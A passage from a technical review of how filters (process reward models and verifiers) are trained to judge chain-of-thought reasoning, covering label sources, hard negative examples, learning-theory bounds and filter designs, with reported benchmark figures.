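Kawabata and Sugawara also tried to improve the labels without GPT-4 or extra human work. In their method, REPS, the generator itself acts as the judge and only has to pick the better of two chains.

For each training question, eight solutions with right answers are collected and paired off. The generator, Llama-2 7B, compares each pair five times to pick the more factual and logically consistent chain. The order of the two chains alternates because models tend to favour one position. The chain that wins most of the five comparisons goes on to the next round, and the winner of the final round becomes a positive training example. This takes seven matches, or 35 comparisons, per question.

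The table gives the rationale accuracy of the resulting filters on the five-candidate test. In "direct scoring", an alternative method, the generator scores each chain from 1 to 5, again five times, and the chain with the highest average becomes the positive.

| Questions | Answer labels | Direct scoring | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90% | 44.99% | 53.05% |
| DROP | 36.02% | 40.66% | 40.90% |
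| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 30.39% | 38.96% |

The tournament improved rationale accuracy on all three sets, while final-answer accuracy rose much less. On ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA, comparing chains worked far better than scoring them, but it made almost no difference on DROP. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller gain on DROP to its arithmetic, where flawed reasoning rarely gives the right answer and the answer labels are already fairly good.

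GPT-4 selected the valid chains in the test, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4. A manual check of 100 random pairs of chains chosen by the two filters gave some independent support. The tournament-trained filter's choice won 60% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset.

A tournament always produces a winner, which becomes a positive example even when every chain is invalid. If each right-answer solution on StrategyQA has a 19% chance of being valid, independently of the others, all eight will be invalid for about 19% of questions. The true figure is probably higher, because some questions are much harder than others and their solutions tend to be invalid together. The method also considers only chains whose final answers match the answer key, so it can't recover a valid chain whose answer was scored wrong.

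When Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of candidates from 4 to as many as 64 and the comparisons per match from 3 to as many as 20, rationale accuracy fell and the winning chains got longer. A majority vote can cancel out random mistakes, but it reinforces a bias that every vote shares, such as language models' tendency to prefer longer text. Each extra comparison is another chance for that bias to affect the outcome.

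### Human step labels

People can judge the reasoning without relying on the final answer, but this takes much more work. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Every step before the first major mistake got a positive label, and the rest got negative labels. After removing about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

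Human labels are least certain for solutions that reach the right answer but may contain a mistake. Among the right-answer solutions chosen by majority vote, both raters found a mistake in 4.8%, and at least one did in 18.0%. The 11.4% error rate reported earlier is the average across raters.

Harder tasks add to the work of labelling. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that longer chains take more time to evaluate, and that people may need help from models once tasks approach the limits of expert ability. There is also little evidence from subjects other than mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls the filter trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels "much more reliable" than the one trained on final answers, but adds that it is unknown how broadly the results hold outside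 mathematics.

### Comparing completions, judges and people

Zhang and colleagues trained filters from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. The completion labels and judge labels covered the same 860,000 chains, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues and covered a different set of about 264,000 chains.

The filters were tested on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a filter must find the first faulty step in a chain or recognise that there isn't one. The score is the harmonic mean of the filter's accuracy on faulty chains and its accuracy on sound ones, so a filter can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

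| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Strong model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Completion labels gave the best filter on the easy problems of GSM8K but by far the worst on the two olympiad-level sets. On Omni-MATH, the completion-trained filter recognised only 54% of sound chains, compared with 95% for the judge-trained filter. This may be because completers often fail on hard problems even after a sound step. Human labels did best overall with less than a third as many chains, but the chains were different, so this result is less clear-cut than the comparison between completions and the judge.

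The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the filters to choose among eight solutions and counted right answers. With completion labels, the filters averaged 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small. A filter also gains nothing on this measure by rejecting a right answer with an invalid chain, and it may lose accuracy if it picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. *Math-Shepherd*, which also measured final answers, reported that its labels beat human ones on MATH.

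ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Judging from the published percentages, a filter trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 19 of them, and one trained on human labels located it in 174. Zhang and colleagues reached 290 by combining two automatic sources of labels, completions and a judge. They kept a chain for training only if both sources agreed on where its first error was, or that it had none.

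In an earlier trial on the 860,000 chains, this rule removed about 60% of the data, and the filter trained on the remainder performed about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Agreement between the two sources is useful because they tend to make different mistakes. A completer may recover from a false statement that a judge would detect, and a judge may miss a slip that makes every completion fail.

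Filters can also learn more from answer labels when training takes account of how one faulty step spoils a chain. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a filter to estimate, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the chain so far contains an error. They then combine these into one probability for the whole chain:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

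The formula gives more weight to higher error probabilities, especially when α is small. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, it gives 0.87 with α = 0.2, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Training compares P with the answer label, and the filter has to learn which step is responsible. This method doesn't require running any completions. On the *Math-Shepherd* chains, it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for completion labels.

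The method assumes that a chain with a positive label has no faulty steps, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. In a separate experiment, they replaced the answer labels with whole-chain labels derived from human step labels. The resulting filter performed nearly as well as one trained on the step labels. This suggests that a filter can be trained without labels that locate the error, provided that the label for the whole chain is correct.

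*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) avoids part of the problem by applying the answer label only to the end of the chain and using other training signals for the earlier steps. It also starts from data that an existing reward model has ranked and filtered, which removes some right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

### Formal checks

If each step of a chain can be written in symbols, a program can check whether it follows from the earlier steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a symbolic chain that a program has verified. They insert an error at a chosen step, recompute everything after it, and confirm that the altered step can't be derived from the earlier ones. They then translate both versions into ordinary language. The label gives the position of the first error and doesn't depend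 on the final answer, so a faulty chain that reached the right answer would still be labelled invalid.

However, the check applies to the symbols, while the filter reads the translation. If the translation drops a condition or adds a false statement, the label may be wrong. Chi and Wang report that their data helped filters choose better solutions on logic benchmarks, but they call the evidence of transfer to mathematics preliminary. Formal labels are also hard to obtain for questions like those in StrategyQA, because someone would first have to put the relevant facts about the world into symbols and confirm them.

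## Finding invalid examples: weaker reasoners and harder negatives

However researchers label their chains, the filter needs invalid ones to learn from, and a well-trained generator produces few. Wu and colleagues had this problem on ScienceQA. After training on the set's 12,726 training questions, their reasoner answered about 90% of them correctly. One chain per question therefore gives about 11,450 positives and only 1,270 negatives, so a filter that accepted every chain would be right about 90% of the time.

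To get more negatives, Wu and colleagues sampled chains from a weaker reasoner, which answered only 60% of the training questions correctly. Sampling one chain per question would yield about 5,090 wrong answers. The labels on these negatives are probably accurate. When people read 50 chains that had led the mid-sized system to wrong answers on test questions, they judged the reasoning correct in only one.

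### Learning who wrote the chain

The weaker reasoner may introduce a different problem. Suppose all the positives come from the stronger reasoner, and the negatives are its 1,270 wrong answers plus the weaker one's 5,090. A filter could then be right on about 93% of this training set just by recognising which model wrote each chain and rejecting everything from the weaker one. That filter would be useless afterwards, because it would accept every chain from the stronger reasoner.

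Small generators leave recognisable traces. For example, one chain that Wu and colleagues print, from a question about what dogs need, contains the phrase "growth, development, or development". A filter could learn to reject such clumsy repetition without learning anything about reasoning.

This risk is an inference that Wu and colleagues did not test. Their results do rule out the extreme case, in which a filter judges chains only by which generator wrote them. All the chains in each test came from a single generator, so such a filter would have accepted or rejected them all. The mid-sized filter instead classified 77% of the mid-sized generator's right-answer chains correctly and 76% of its wrong-answer chains. A milder version of the problem is still possible. If clumsy writing tends to accompany errors, a filter that relies on it will do fairly well overall but miss the errors in well-written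 chains.

The most direct precaution is to take positives and negatives in the same proportion from each reasoner. The weaker reasoner also gets about 7,640 questions right, so the training set could contain 5,090 positives and 5,090 negatives from it, and 1,270 of each from the stronger one. The source of a chain then doesn't predict its label. This leaves about 10,000 of the stronger reasoner's positives unused, unless training gives its negatives extra weight instead.

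Researchers can also train a classifier to predict which reasoner wrote a chain, using only chains with the same label. If it predicts well, the filter could be using the writer's identity as a shortcut, though it may not be. Comparing the filter's scores for valid chains from the two reasoners would help show whether it is. Researchers should also report results separately for each reasoner, since a filter could have a good average and still miss most of the stronger reasoner's mistakes.

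Researchers could also collect negatives without a weaker reasoner. The 90% figure is high partly because the reasoner had already seen the questions, and the mid-sized system got only 79% of the test questions right. One way is to split the training questions into five parts, train a reasoner on four and sample chains for the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been held out once. This would take five training runs and, at 79% accuracy, yield about 2,600 negatives, all from the kind of generator whose chains the filter will check.

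### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

Negatives from a weak reasoner may also be too easy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models, including GPT-4o, as both generators and filters. Each model judged solutions from all 15 to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The filters had no special training, and the prompt asked them to explain their judgement before giving a verdict. To keep the comparison fair, the team measured how often filters rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

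Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every filter showed a similar decline in all three subjects. The filters also accepted slightly more of the right answers from stronger generators, so acceptance rates generally rose for both right and wrong answers as the solutions improved.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of mistake generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or get basic sums wrong. A strong generator may overlook a case early on but reason consistently afterwards, so nothing in the later steps looks suspicious. A separate model checked the wrong solutions for contradictions and basic mathematical errors, and found fewer of them as the generators got stronger.

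The filter and the stronger generator both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so shared blind spots may also have contributed to the drop to 17%. Zhou and colleagues cite a concurrent study that found checking particularly effective when the checker and generator come from different families. But filters from other families showed the same trend, which shared blind spots can't explain.

Wu and colleagues suspected something similar, but their evidence is weaker. Their large filter rejected 82% of the mid-sized generator's roughly 880 wrong-answer chains and 78% of the large generator's roughly 640, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that a larger generator's invalid chains look more like valid ones, but on their own measure of similarity to the reference chains, the large generator's wrong-answer chains scored slightly lower than the mid-sized generator's (0.847 against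 0.860). Another possible explanation is that the large generator's wrong answers came on harder questions.

A filter trained mainly on a weak reasoner's mistakes would be trained on few coherent mistakes. This is also an inference, since Zhou and colleagues did not train any filters. They also counted every solution with a correct final answer as correct, so their rejection rates don't cover right answers with invalid chains.

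### Making convincing wrong chains

Several groups have tried to produce negatives that are harder to spot. The simplest method is to change a step in a valid chain, as Chi and Wang did with symbolic chains. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that such edits can leave superficial traces for the filter to exploit. The filter would then learn to detect editing, much as it might learn to detect the weaker reasoner. Agrawal and colleagues use this to argue for their own method but don't measure the size of the effect.

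Instead of editing chains, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a generator to be wrong convincingly. They first trained a reward model to score right answers above wrong ones. They then used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with this reward:

- 1 + λᵣr + λ_c c for a properly formatted solution with a wrong answer;
- λ_c c for a properly formatted solution with a right answer;
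- −1 for a badly formatted solution.

Here r is the reward model's score, and c is a score from a language model that judges whether the reasoning is relevant, consistent and clearly written. Both run from 0 to 1, and the two λs are their weights. The highest rewards therefore go to wrong answers with reasoning that looks good.

The reward model gave most ordinary wrong answers a negative raw score, but it scored the new generator's wrong answers almost as high as right ones. In one example, a convincing wrong solution scored 3.34, while a correct one scored 3.21. The generator had been trained to score well on this same reward model, so these scores are less impressive than they seem. A more independent analysis, in which a different model classified the errors, found mostly logical errors in the ordinary wrong answers. The convincing ones more often relied on a false fact or the wrong theorem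 within an otherwise coherent argument.

Di and colleagues used these chains to train reasoners, not filters. They paired each convincing wrong solution with a right one and trained the reasoner to prefer the right one. Across seven benchmarks, this raised the average scores of three models by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points over reinforcement learning alone. (The paper's headline gain of 2.03 points matches the gap to another baseline, a model that had also trained on wrong chains.) Ordinary wrong answers, used the same way, lowered the average for all three models. Harder negatives were better than easy ones, but the gain was small, and a filter might benefit more or less than a reasoner.

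A filter and a generator can also train against each other. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) reward a generator for errors that a step-scoring filter misses, while the filter learns to catch them, so the negatives get harder as the filter improves. Averaged over several mathematics benchmarks, the resulting filter raised final-answer accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other step-scoring model, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike the training data. Because these results measure only final answers, they don't show how often the filter rejects faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer.

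### Later steps as negatives

Negatives are also scarce among step labels, even when most chains are faulty. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, only 14.2% of chains are correct throughout, but 73.1% of steps are correct, because a faulty chain usually contains several good steps before its first error. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance trains filters to accept too many faulty steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark for step-scoring models, Zhang and colleagues' filter accepted 69.3% of the faulty steps. But GenPRM-7B, another model in the comparison, accepted only 26% of them and rejected almost half of the correct steps.

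Their method, PRISM, further trains Zhang and colleagues' filter on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution, and one is correct while the other isn't. If r⁺ is the filter's score for the correct step and r⁻ its score for the other, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is a contrastive loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give the same loss as scores of 0.15 and 0.10. Only the gap matters when a system chooses between two continuations, but a filter that accepts or rejects a single chain also needs its scores to fall on the right side of a threshold, which this loss does nothing to ensure.

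The human labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues added more by using later steps from the same solution as negatives at earlier points, which brought the total to about 220,000. Training began with pairs that the existing filter already separated by a wide margin and moved on to closer ones. The team dropped the hardest pairs, those in which the filter scored the negative higher, because they are too difficult to learn from reliably. About 132,000 pairs remained.

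| Further training | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 human-labelled pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, from easy pairs to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (contrastive loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The fourth row counts against the claim that imbalance is the main cause. Every pair contains one positive and one negative, so the labels are balanced, yet false acceptance fell by only about two points. Balancing the data did little by itself, at least for a filter that had already been trained. The large improvement came only when the later-step negatives and the contrastive loss were combined.

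False rejection also tripled, and its effect compounds over the steps of a chain. If a system rejects a chain whenever the filter rejects one of its steps, and the filter's errors are independent, a valid ten-step chain would pass 64% of the time before PRISM and 26% afterwards. Real errors probably cluster in certain chains, which would raise both figures, and a different threshold would also change them. Agrawal and colleagues accept the increase in false rejections because they expect false acceptances to do more damage when a system selects among many solutions.

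### Is a true step invalid if it comes too early?

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a later step may be correct on its own. Their example is a solution to a quadratic equation that states the root before the simplifications that lead to it. The statement is true and follows from the question, but no earlier step supports it. Wang and colleagues' annotators would probably call this a jump in reasoning, but it wouldn't count as an error under Yeadon and colleagues' definition, which requires a false claim.

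Sometimes the order of steps doesn't matter. A solution that adds the cost of apples to the cost of pears can work out either cost first. If the original solution starts with the apples, PRISM can use the pear step as a negative in place of the apple step, even though starting with the pears is valid. The contrastive loss makes this less serious because it only trains the filter to score the original next step above the negative. Favoring the usual order does little harm in ranking, but it could make the filter reject valid chains when the scores decide whether a chain passes.

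The results suggest that the filter learned something about order and repetition. PRISM raised the average score in PRMBench's category for redundant steps and circular reasoning from 52.1 to 59.7, while the average for soundness stayed at 71.0. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, training raised the share of faulty chains in which the filter located the error from 54.6% to 58.5%, but lowered the share of sound chains it recognised from 85.5% to 72.6%. The combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

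On PRMBench, PRISM has a better trade-off between the two errors across a range of thresholds. But it is also stricter, so the fall in false acceptance from 69.3% to 47.1% overstates how much better it has become at recognising false reasoning.

### The negatives that wrong answers leave out

The negatives from the weaker reasoner, the generator's own mistakes and Di and colleagues' convincing chains all have wrong answers. However hard these negatives are, they can't include a chain that reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s.

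Researchers rely on wrong answers because they are an easy sign that something went wrong. When Di and colleagues let their generator produce negatives with right answers too, the reasoner's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, below the 33.3% it scored before any of this training. Presumably, many of the supposed negatives were valid solutions, so the reasoner was learning to avoid good reasoning.

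Right-answer negatives therefore need other evidence that the reasoning is faulty, such as the verdict of a judge or a human reader. On StrategyQA, the judgements that Kawabata and Sugawara collected from GPT-4 would supply many, because nearly half of all solutions had a right answer and an invalid chain. Such chains are rarer on ScienceQA. If the 6% rate for Wu and colleagues' mid-sized generator held for the training questions, about 690 of the 11,450 positives would have invalid chains. That very rough estimate is more than half the number of negatives that the stronger reasoner supplied. Finding these chains would mean checking every positive.

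Researchers can also construct invalid examples. Kawabata and Sugawara, for instance, swapped the right answer into wrong solutions, and these could serve as negatives instead of positives. But the new answer often wouldn't match the last step, so a filter could learn to detect that mismatch and still accept the solution that cancels the 6s, where the answer matches the working.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, use a score that can pick out such chains without relying on the answer. Their program compares a solution with a reference solution and measures several kinds of error. It combines four of them into what they call absurdity:

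absurdity = 0.35 × logic + 0.30 × structure + 0.20 × order + 0.15 × meaning.

The logic term covers contradictions and conclusions that don't follow, and the structure term covers missing or redundant steps. The formula doesn't include the final answer, so a solution can score badly even when its answer is right. Because the score compares each solution with a single reference, a valid solution that takes an unusual route may appear to have missing steps, extra steps and a strange order. Lu and colleagues use the score to train a small reasoner, so its value for training a filter is unknown.

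### What learning theory can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples a filter needs under ideal conditions. They assume a set H of candidate filters, one of which is perfect, and training chains with accurate labels that also identify the first faulty step. Learning means choosing any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training chains. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

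m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

training chains. The reasoning is short. A candidate with a higher error rate than ε gets through m chains without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and this many chains makes it unlikely that any such candidate survives. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, m is about 370. With a million million candidates, it is still only about 645.

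The guarantee applies only to chains from the same distribution as the training set. In the mixture of strong and weak reasoners described earlier, the stronger reasoner's wrong answers make up about 7% of the chains. A filter could accept all of them and still have an error rate of only about 7% on the mixture, even though these are the only negatives it would meet in use. Balcan and colleagues note that the distribution can also change if a generator rewrites the step the filter rejected and tries again, and the guarantee doesn't cover the new chain.

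They therefore consider a stronger goal, that the filter reject every faulty chain on most problems, no matter who wrote it. This takes a similar number of training problems, but only works if the set of possible steps is finite and a reference solver supplies all the correct chains for each training problem. Every possible departure from those chains then becomes a negative. A problem with one correct chain of ten steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point would have 9,990 negatives. These are enough because every faulty chain departs from the correct ones at some step, and the filter checks each step in turn. A departure counts as a negative regardless of the final answer, even if it would later have reached the right one.

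Reasoning now counts as correct only if it matches the reference solver's, so the filter will reject a valid chain that takes a different route or a true step that comes too early.

Most problems have too many correct chains to list. If the training set has only one random correct chain per problem, a filter can still reject every faulty chain by accepting a chain only when every candidate filter that fits the training data accepts it. This works because the perfect filter is one of those candidates. But for the filter to also accept most valid chains, the number of training examples may have to grow in proportion to |H|, the number of candidate filters, instead of its logarithm.

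In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different group of chains, and only one of the groups is faulty. A correct chain shows only that its own group is sound, so the learner has to see examples from a large share of the groups. Learning is much easier when each candidate allows a different subset of n axioms. There are then 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

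*Verify to Amplify* (2026) finds a similar gap when a filter judges chains one at a time and learns from its mistakes. If the filter may make both kinds of error, it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates lead to at most about 20 mistakes. If the filter must never accept a faulty chain, some sets of a million candidates can force it to make 999,999 mistakes, all of them false rejections.

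## Choosing and training the model that judges

In learning theory, a filter is any rule that accepts some chains and rejects others. In practice, it is usually a language model with some further training, and its builders choose what it reads, what it outputs and what the training rewards. Four designs are common: a classifier that reads the whole chain, a model that scores each step, a verifier that writes a critique before its verdict, and a scorer that follows a marking guide for each problem.

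### A classifier for the whole chain

Wu and colleagues used the simplest design. The encoder of T5, a Google language model, turns the question followed by the chain into numbers, and a linear layer computes their weighted sum. A classifier of this kind converts the sum into a probability p that the chain's label is "valid", and accepts the chain if p is high enough.

Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy, the loss given earlier for answer labels. For a chain with score p and label y, the loss ℓ(p, y) is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. If y is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

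Wu and colleagues started the filter from the trained weights of the answerer, the model that produces the final answer, and report that this made training faster and the filter more accurate. But the answerer had learned to answer questions without a chain as well as to extract answers from chains, so the filter may have learned to compare the chain's conclusion with the answer it would have given without the chain, and largely ignore the steps. They did not test for this, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the filter distinguishes valid chains from invalid ones.

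A larger filter, with 770 million parameters instead of 220 million, made fewer errors of both kinds on the mid-sized generator's chains.

### A score for each step

A step-scoring model reads the question and the chain up to step t, and outputs a probability pₜ that the step is correct. It repeats this for every step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, give the usual loss for a chain with process labels z₁, z₂ and so on:

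L = (1/T′) [ℓ(p₁, z₁) + ℓ(p₂, z₂) + … + ℓ(p_T′, z_T′)],

where T′ is the first faulty step, or the last step if there is no fault. The loss ignores everything after T′, because researchers commonly assume that whatever follows a mistake is also wrong. The filter therefore gets no practice on chains that make a mistake and then correct it.

Someone also has to decide where each step ends. Lee and colleagues split chains at blank lines. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that splitting at blank lines disregards the meaning of the text and can make the steps too small, so they made the generator number its steps.

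### From step scores to a verdict

To accept or reject a chain, the system has to combine the step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers using the lowest score, the average or the score of the last step. Others multiply the scores or take their geometric mean, which for a chain of n steps is the nth root of their product.

Suppose a filter accepts any chain that scores at least 0.5. In the table, the faulty chain has one bad step, and its five steps score 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95. The sound chain has no bad steps, but the filter gives each one only 0.75.

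| Rule | Faulty chain | Sound chain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10, reject | 0.75, accept |
| Product | 0.08, reject | 0.24, reject |
| Mean | 0.78, accept | 0.75, accept |
| Geometric mean | 0.61, accept | 0.75, accept |
| Last step | 0.95, accept | 0.75, accept |

Only the minimum classifies both chains correctly. With the mean, the four good steps outweigh the bad one, and the faulty chain even ranks above the sound one.

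Using the product can be reasonable even though it rejects the sound chain. If each score were an accurate probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product would be the probability that the whole chain is correct, and 24% would be a good reason to reject it. But if the filter scores correct steps slightly too low, multiplying the scores compounds those errors and can lead to a sound chain being rejected. The product also penalises length. With every step at 0.95, a five-step chain scores 0.77 and a twenty-step chain scores 0.36.

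The best way to combine step scores also depends on the training labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter trained on completion labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so its last score already takes the whole chain into account, and multiplying the scores would count the same information repeatedly. They found that the last score worked best for such filters, while the product and the minimum worked better for filters trained on labels from people or a judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that the last score did poorly with human step labels. One likely reason is that training on these labels usually stops at the first error, so the filter never learns to score the steps that follow.

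The rule for combining step scores often has little effect on final answers. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between using the minimum, mean, product and last score. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

Similar accuracy can hide large differences in which chains the filter prefers. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) used one Qwen step-scoring model to choose among 32 solutions to each of 500 GSM8K questions. Choosing by the product of the step scores and by their geometric mean each gave 447 right answers, but the two methods picked different chains for 121 questions, and in 107 of those cases both chains had the right answer. Zheng did not establish which of the two chains was sounder, which can't be determined by counting right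 answers.

Zheng also deleted a step from one chain and added the shortened version as a competing candidate. Removing a step removes a score below 1 from the multiplication, which tends to raise the product, but a filter meant to certify reasoning should not favour a chain because a step is missing. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the shortened chain changed the selection about 10 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. For the Qwen model, the difference was only one or two points.

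### A critique before the verdict

A classifier has to reach its verdict without writing anything down. The third design lets the filter reason in text first. It reads the question and the chain, writes a critique, and ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is

p = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)],

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the model gives to each word at the point of the verdict. The filter can write several critiques and average their scores.

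Training uses the ordinary loss for language models. For a critique made up of K tokens (words or parts of words) c₁ to c_K, it is

L = −(1/K) Σ log P(cᵢ | question, chain, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁).

This trains the filter to reproduce the whole critique, of which the verdict is only a small part.

Another language model usually writes the example critiques. Lee and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, and discarded any critique whose verdict disagreed with the label. With answer labels, this step can remove the critiques that a filter for certifying reasoning would need. For example, a critique of the 16/64 chain that objects to the cancelled 6s and concludes "No" is discarded because it disagrees with the answer label, while one that overlooks the problem and concludes "Yes" is kept.

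Zhao and colleagues' filter, GenPRM, critiques each step separately. It analyses the step in words, writes a short Python program to check it, reads the program's output and gives a verdict. On ProcessBench, GenPRM scored 75.2, while a version trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer only yes or no scored 60.0. Combining eight critiques of each step raised GenPRM's score to 80.5.

Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight critiques, a filter trained only on analyses scored 78.8, while one trained only on programs scored 69.6. ProcessBench tests whether a filter can locate the error, so these results are evidence that critiques help a filter judge reasoning, at least in mathematics.

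Writing critiques also takes much longer than classifying. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a classifier took about 0.0005 seconds per chain, while a verifier that wrote ten critiques of the whole chain took 0.057 seconds.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues gave their filter a marking guide, or rubric, for each problem. They built the scorer in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of fault that the team had identified. The team dropped any problem where Gemini's own solution disagreed with the reference answer.
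2. Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10. The solutions came from both a small model and Gemini itself, and the team sampled them so that high, middling and low scores were all well represented. In a manual check of 1,320 scores, 12 were too high and 7 too low.
3. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a problem, its rubric and a solution, and to write an analysis followed by a score. Training began with imitation of examples and continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10.

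A predicted score of 7 when Gemini gave 10 would therefore earn a reward of 0.7.

The instructions for writing rubrics give the example of proving that a quadrilateral is a square. The student can work with sides, angles or diagonals, but must establish enough properties to complete the proof. Showing only that all four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus without right angles. A rubric can accept different proofs, so it is more flexible than comparison with a single reference solution, but each new problem needs its own rubric before the filter can judge solutions to it.

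The researchers then tested how well three filters could detect right answers with invalid chains. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged chains that are invalid) and recall (the share of invalid chains that the filter flags). The rubric scorer's F1 was 0.693. A Qwen model of the same size, prompted with a list of the fault types, scored about 0.55, and an existing step-scoring model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, scored about 0.38.

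If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.693 would mean that about three in ten of the rubric scorer's flags were wrong and that it missed about three in ten invalid chains. The score may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best detection, as they did for the step-scoring model. The rubric scorer's threshold flagged every chain below full marks, but 17.6% of the chains with full marks were still invalid.

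The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because only the rubric scorer had learned from Gemini's judgements. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a strong model may account for some of the gain. They argue that rubrics still help, because marking a solution against specific criteria is easier than judging it with no guide.

Their own data suggest that the teacher matters a great deal. In a separate check against human labels, Gemini had the reference answer and descriptions of the fault types, but no rubrics. It flagged 295 of 304 invalid chains and 93 of 555 valid ones, for a fault-detection F1 of 0.85, compared with the rubric scorer's 0.693. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have used the same solutions.

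A fairer experiment would train the same small model on scores that Gemini gave without rubrics. Mang and colleagues considered this too expensive, estimating about 200 calls to Gemini per problem. But that estimate assumes a separate call for each of about 20 steps in 10 solutions. Scoring whole solutions would take about 10 calls, and the team had already used Gemini to score whole solutions with rubrics.

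### Is step scoring better?

Step scoring has often beaten whole-chain scoring in mathematics, but Lee and colleagues dispute that it is better in general. They used the same base models to train two classifiers and two verifiers that write critiques, with one of each type scoring whole chains and the other scoring steps. In mathematics, the step classifier chose right answers more often than the whole-chain classifier, as in earlier work. Both verifiers did better than either classifier, and the whole-chain verifier was slightly ahead of the step verifier.

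The results changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The two classifiers performed about equally well, the step-by-step verifier fell behind, and the whole-chain verifier did best overall. Much of the training data came from *VersaPRM*.

One of several explanations Lee and colleagues offer is that longer chains give a step-scoring filter more chances to reject a good step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the filter's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-chain filter's error stays within a limit that doesn't depend on length. In the proof, a chain's score is the product of its step scores, so the errors in their logarithms add up. The experiments used the lowest step score instead, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

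The experimental evidence on chain length is mixed. Both step-scoring filters got worse at predicting right answers as chains got longer. Across subjects, the step-by-step verifier's advantage over a majority vote tended to be smaller where chains were longer (correlation −0.61), but the step classifier's advantage had almost no correlation with chain length (−0.06).

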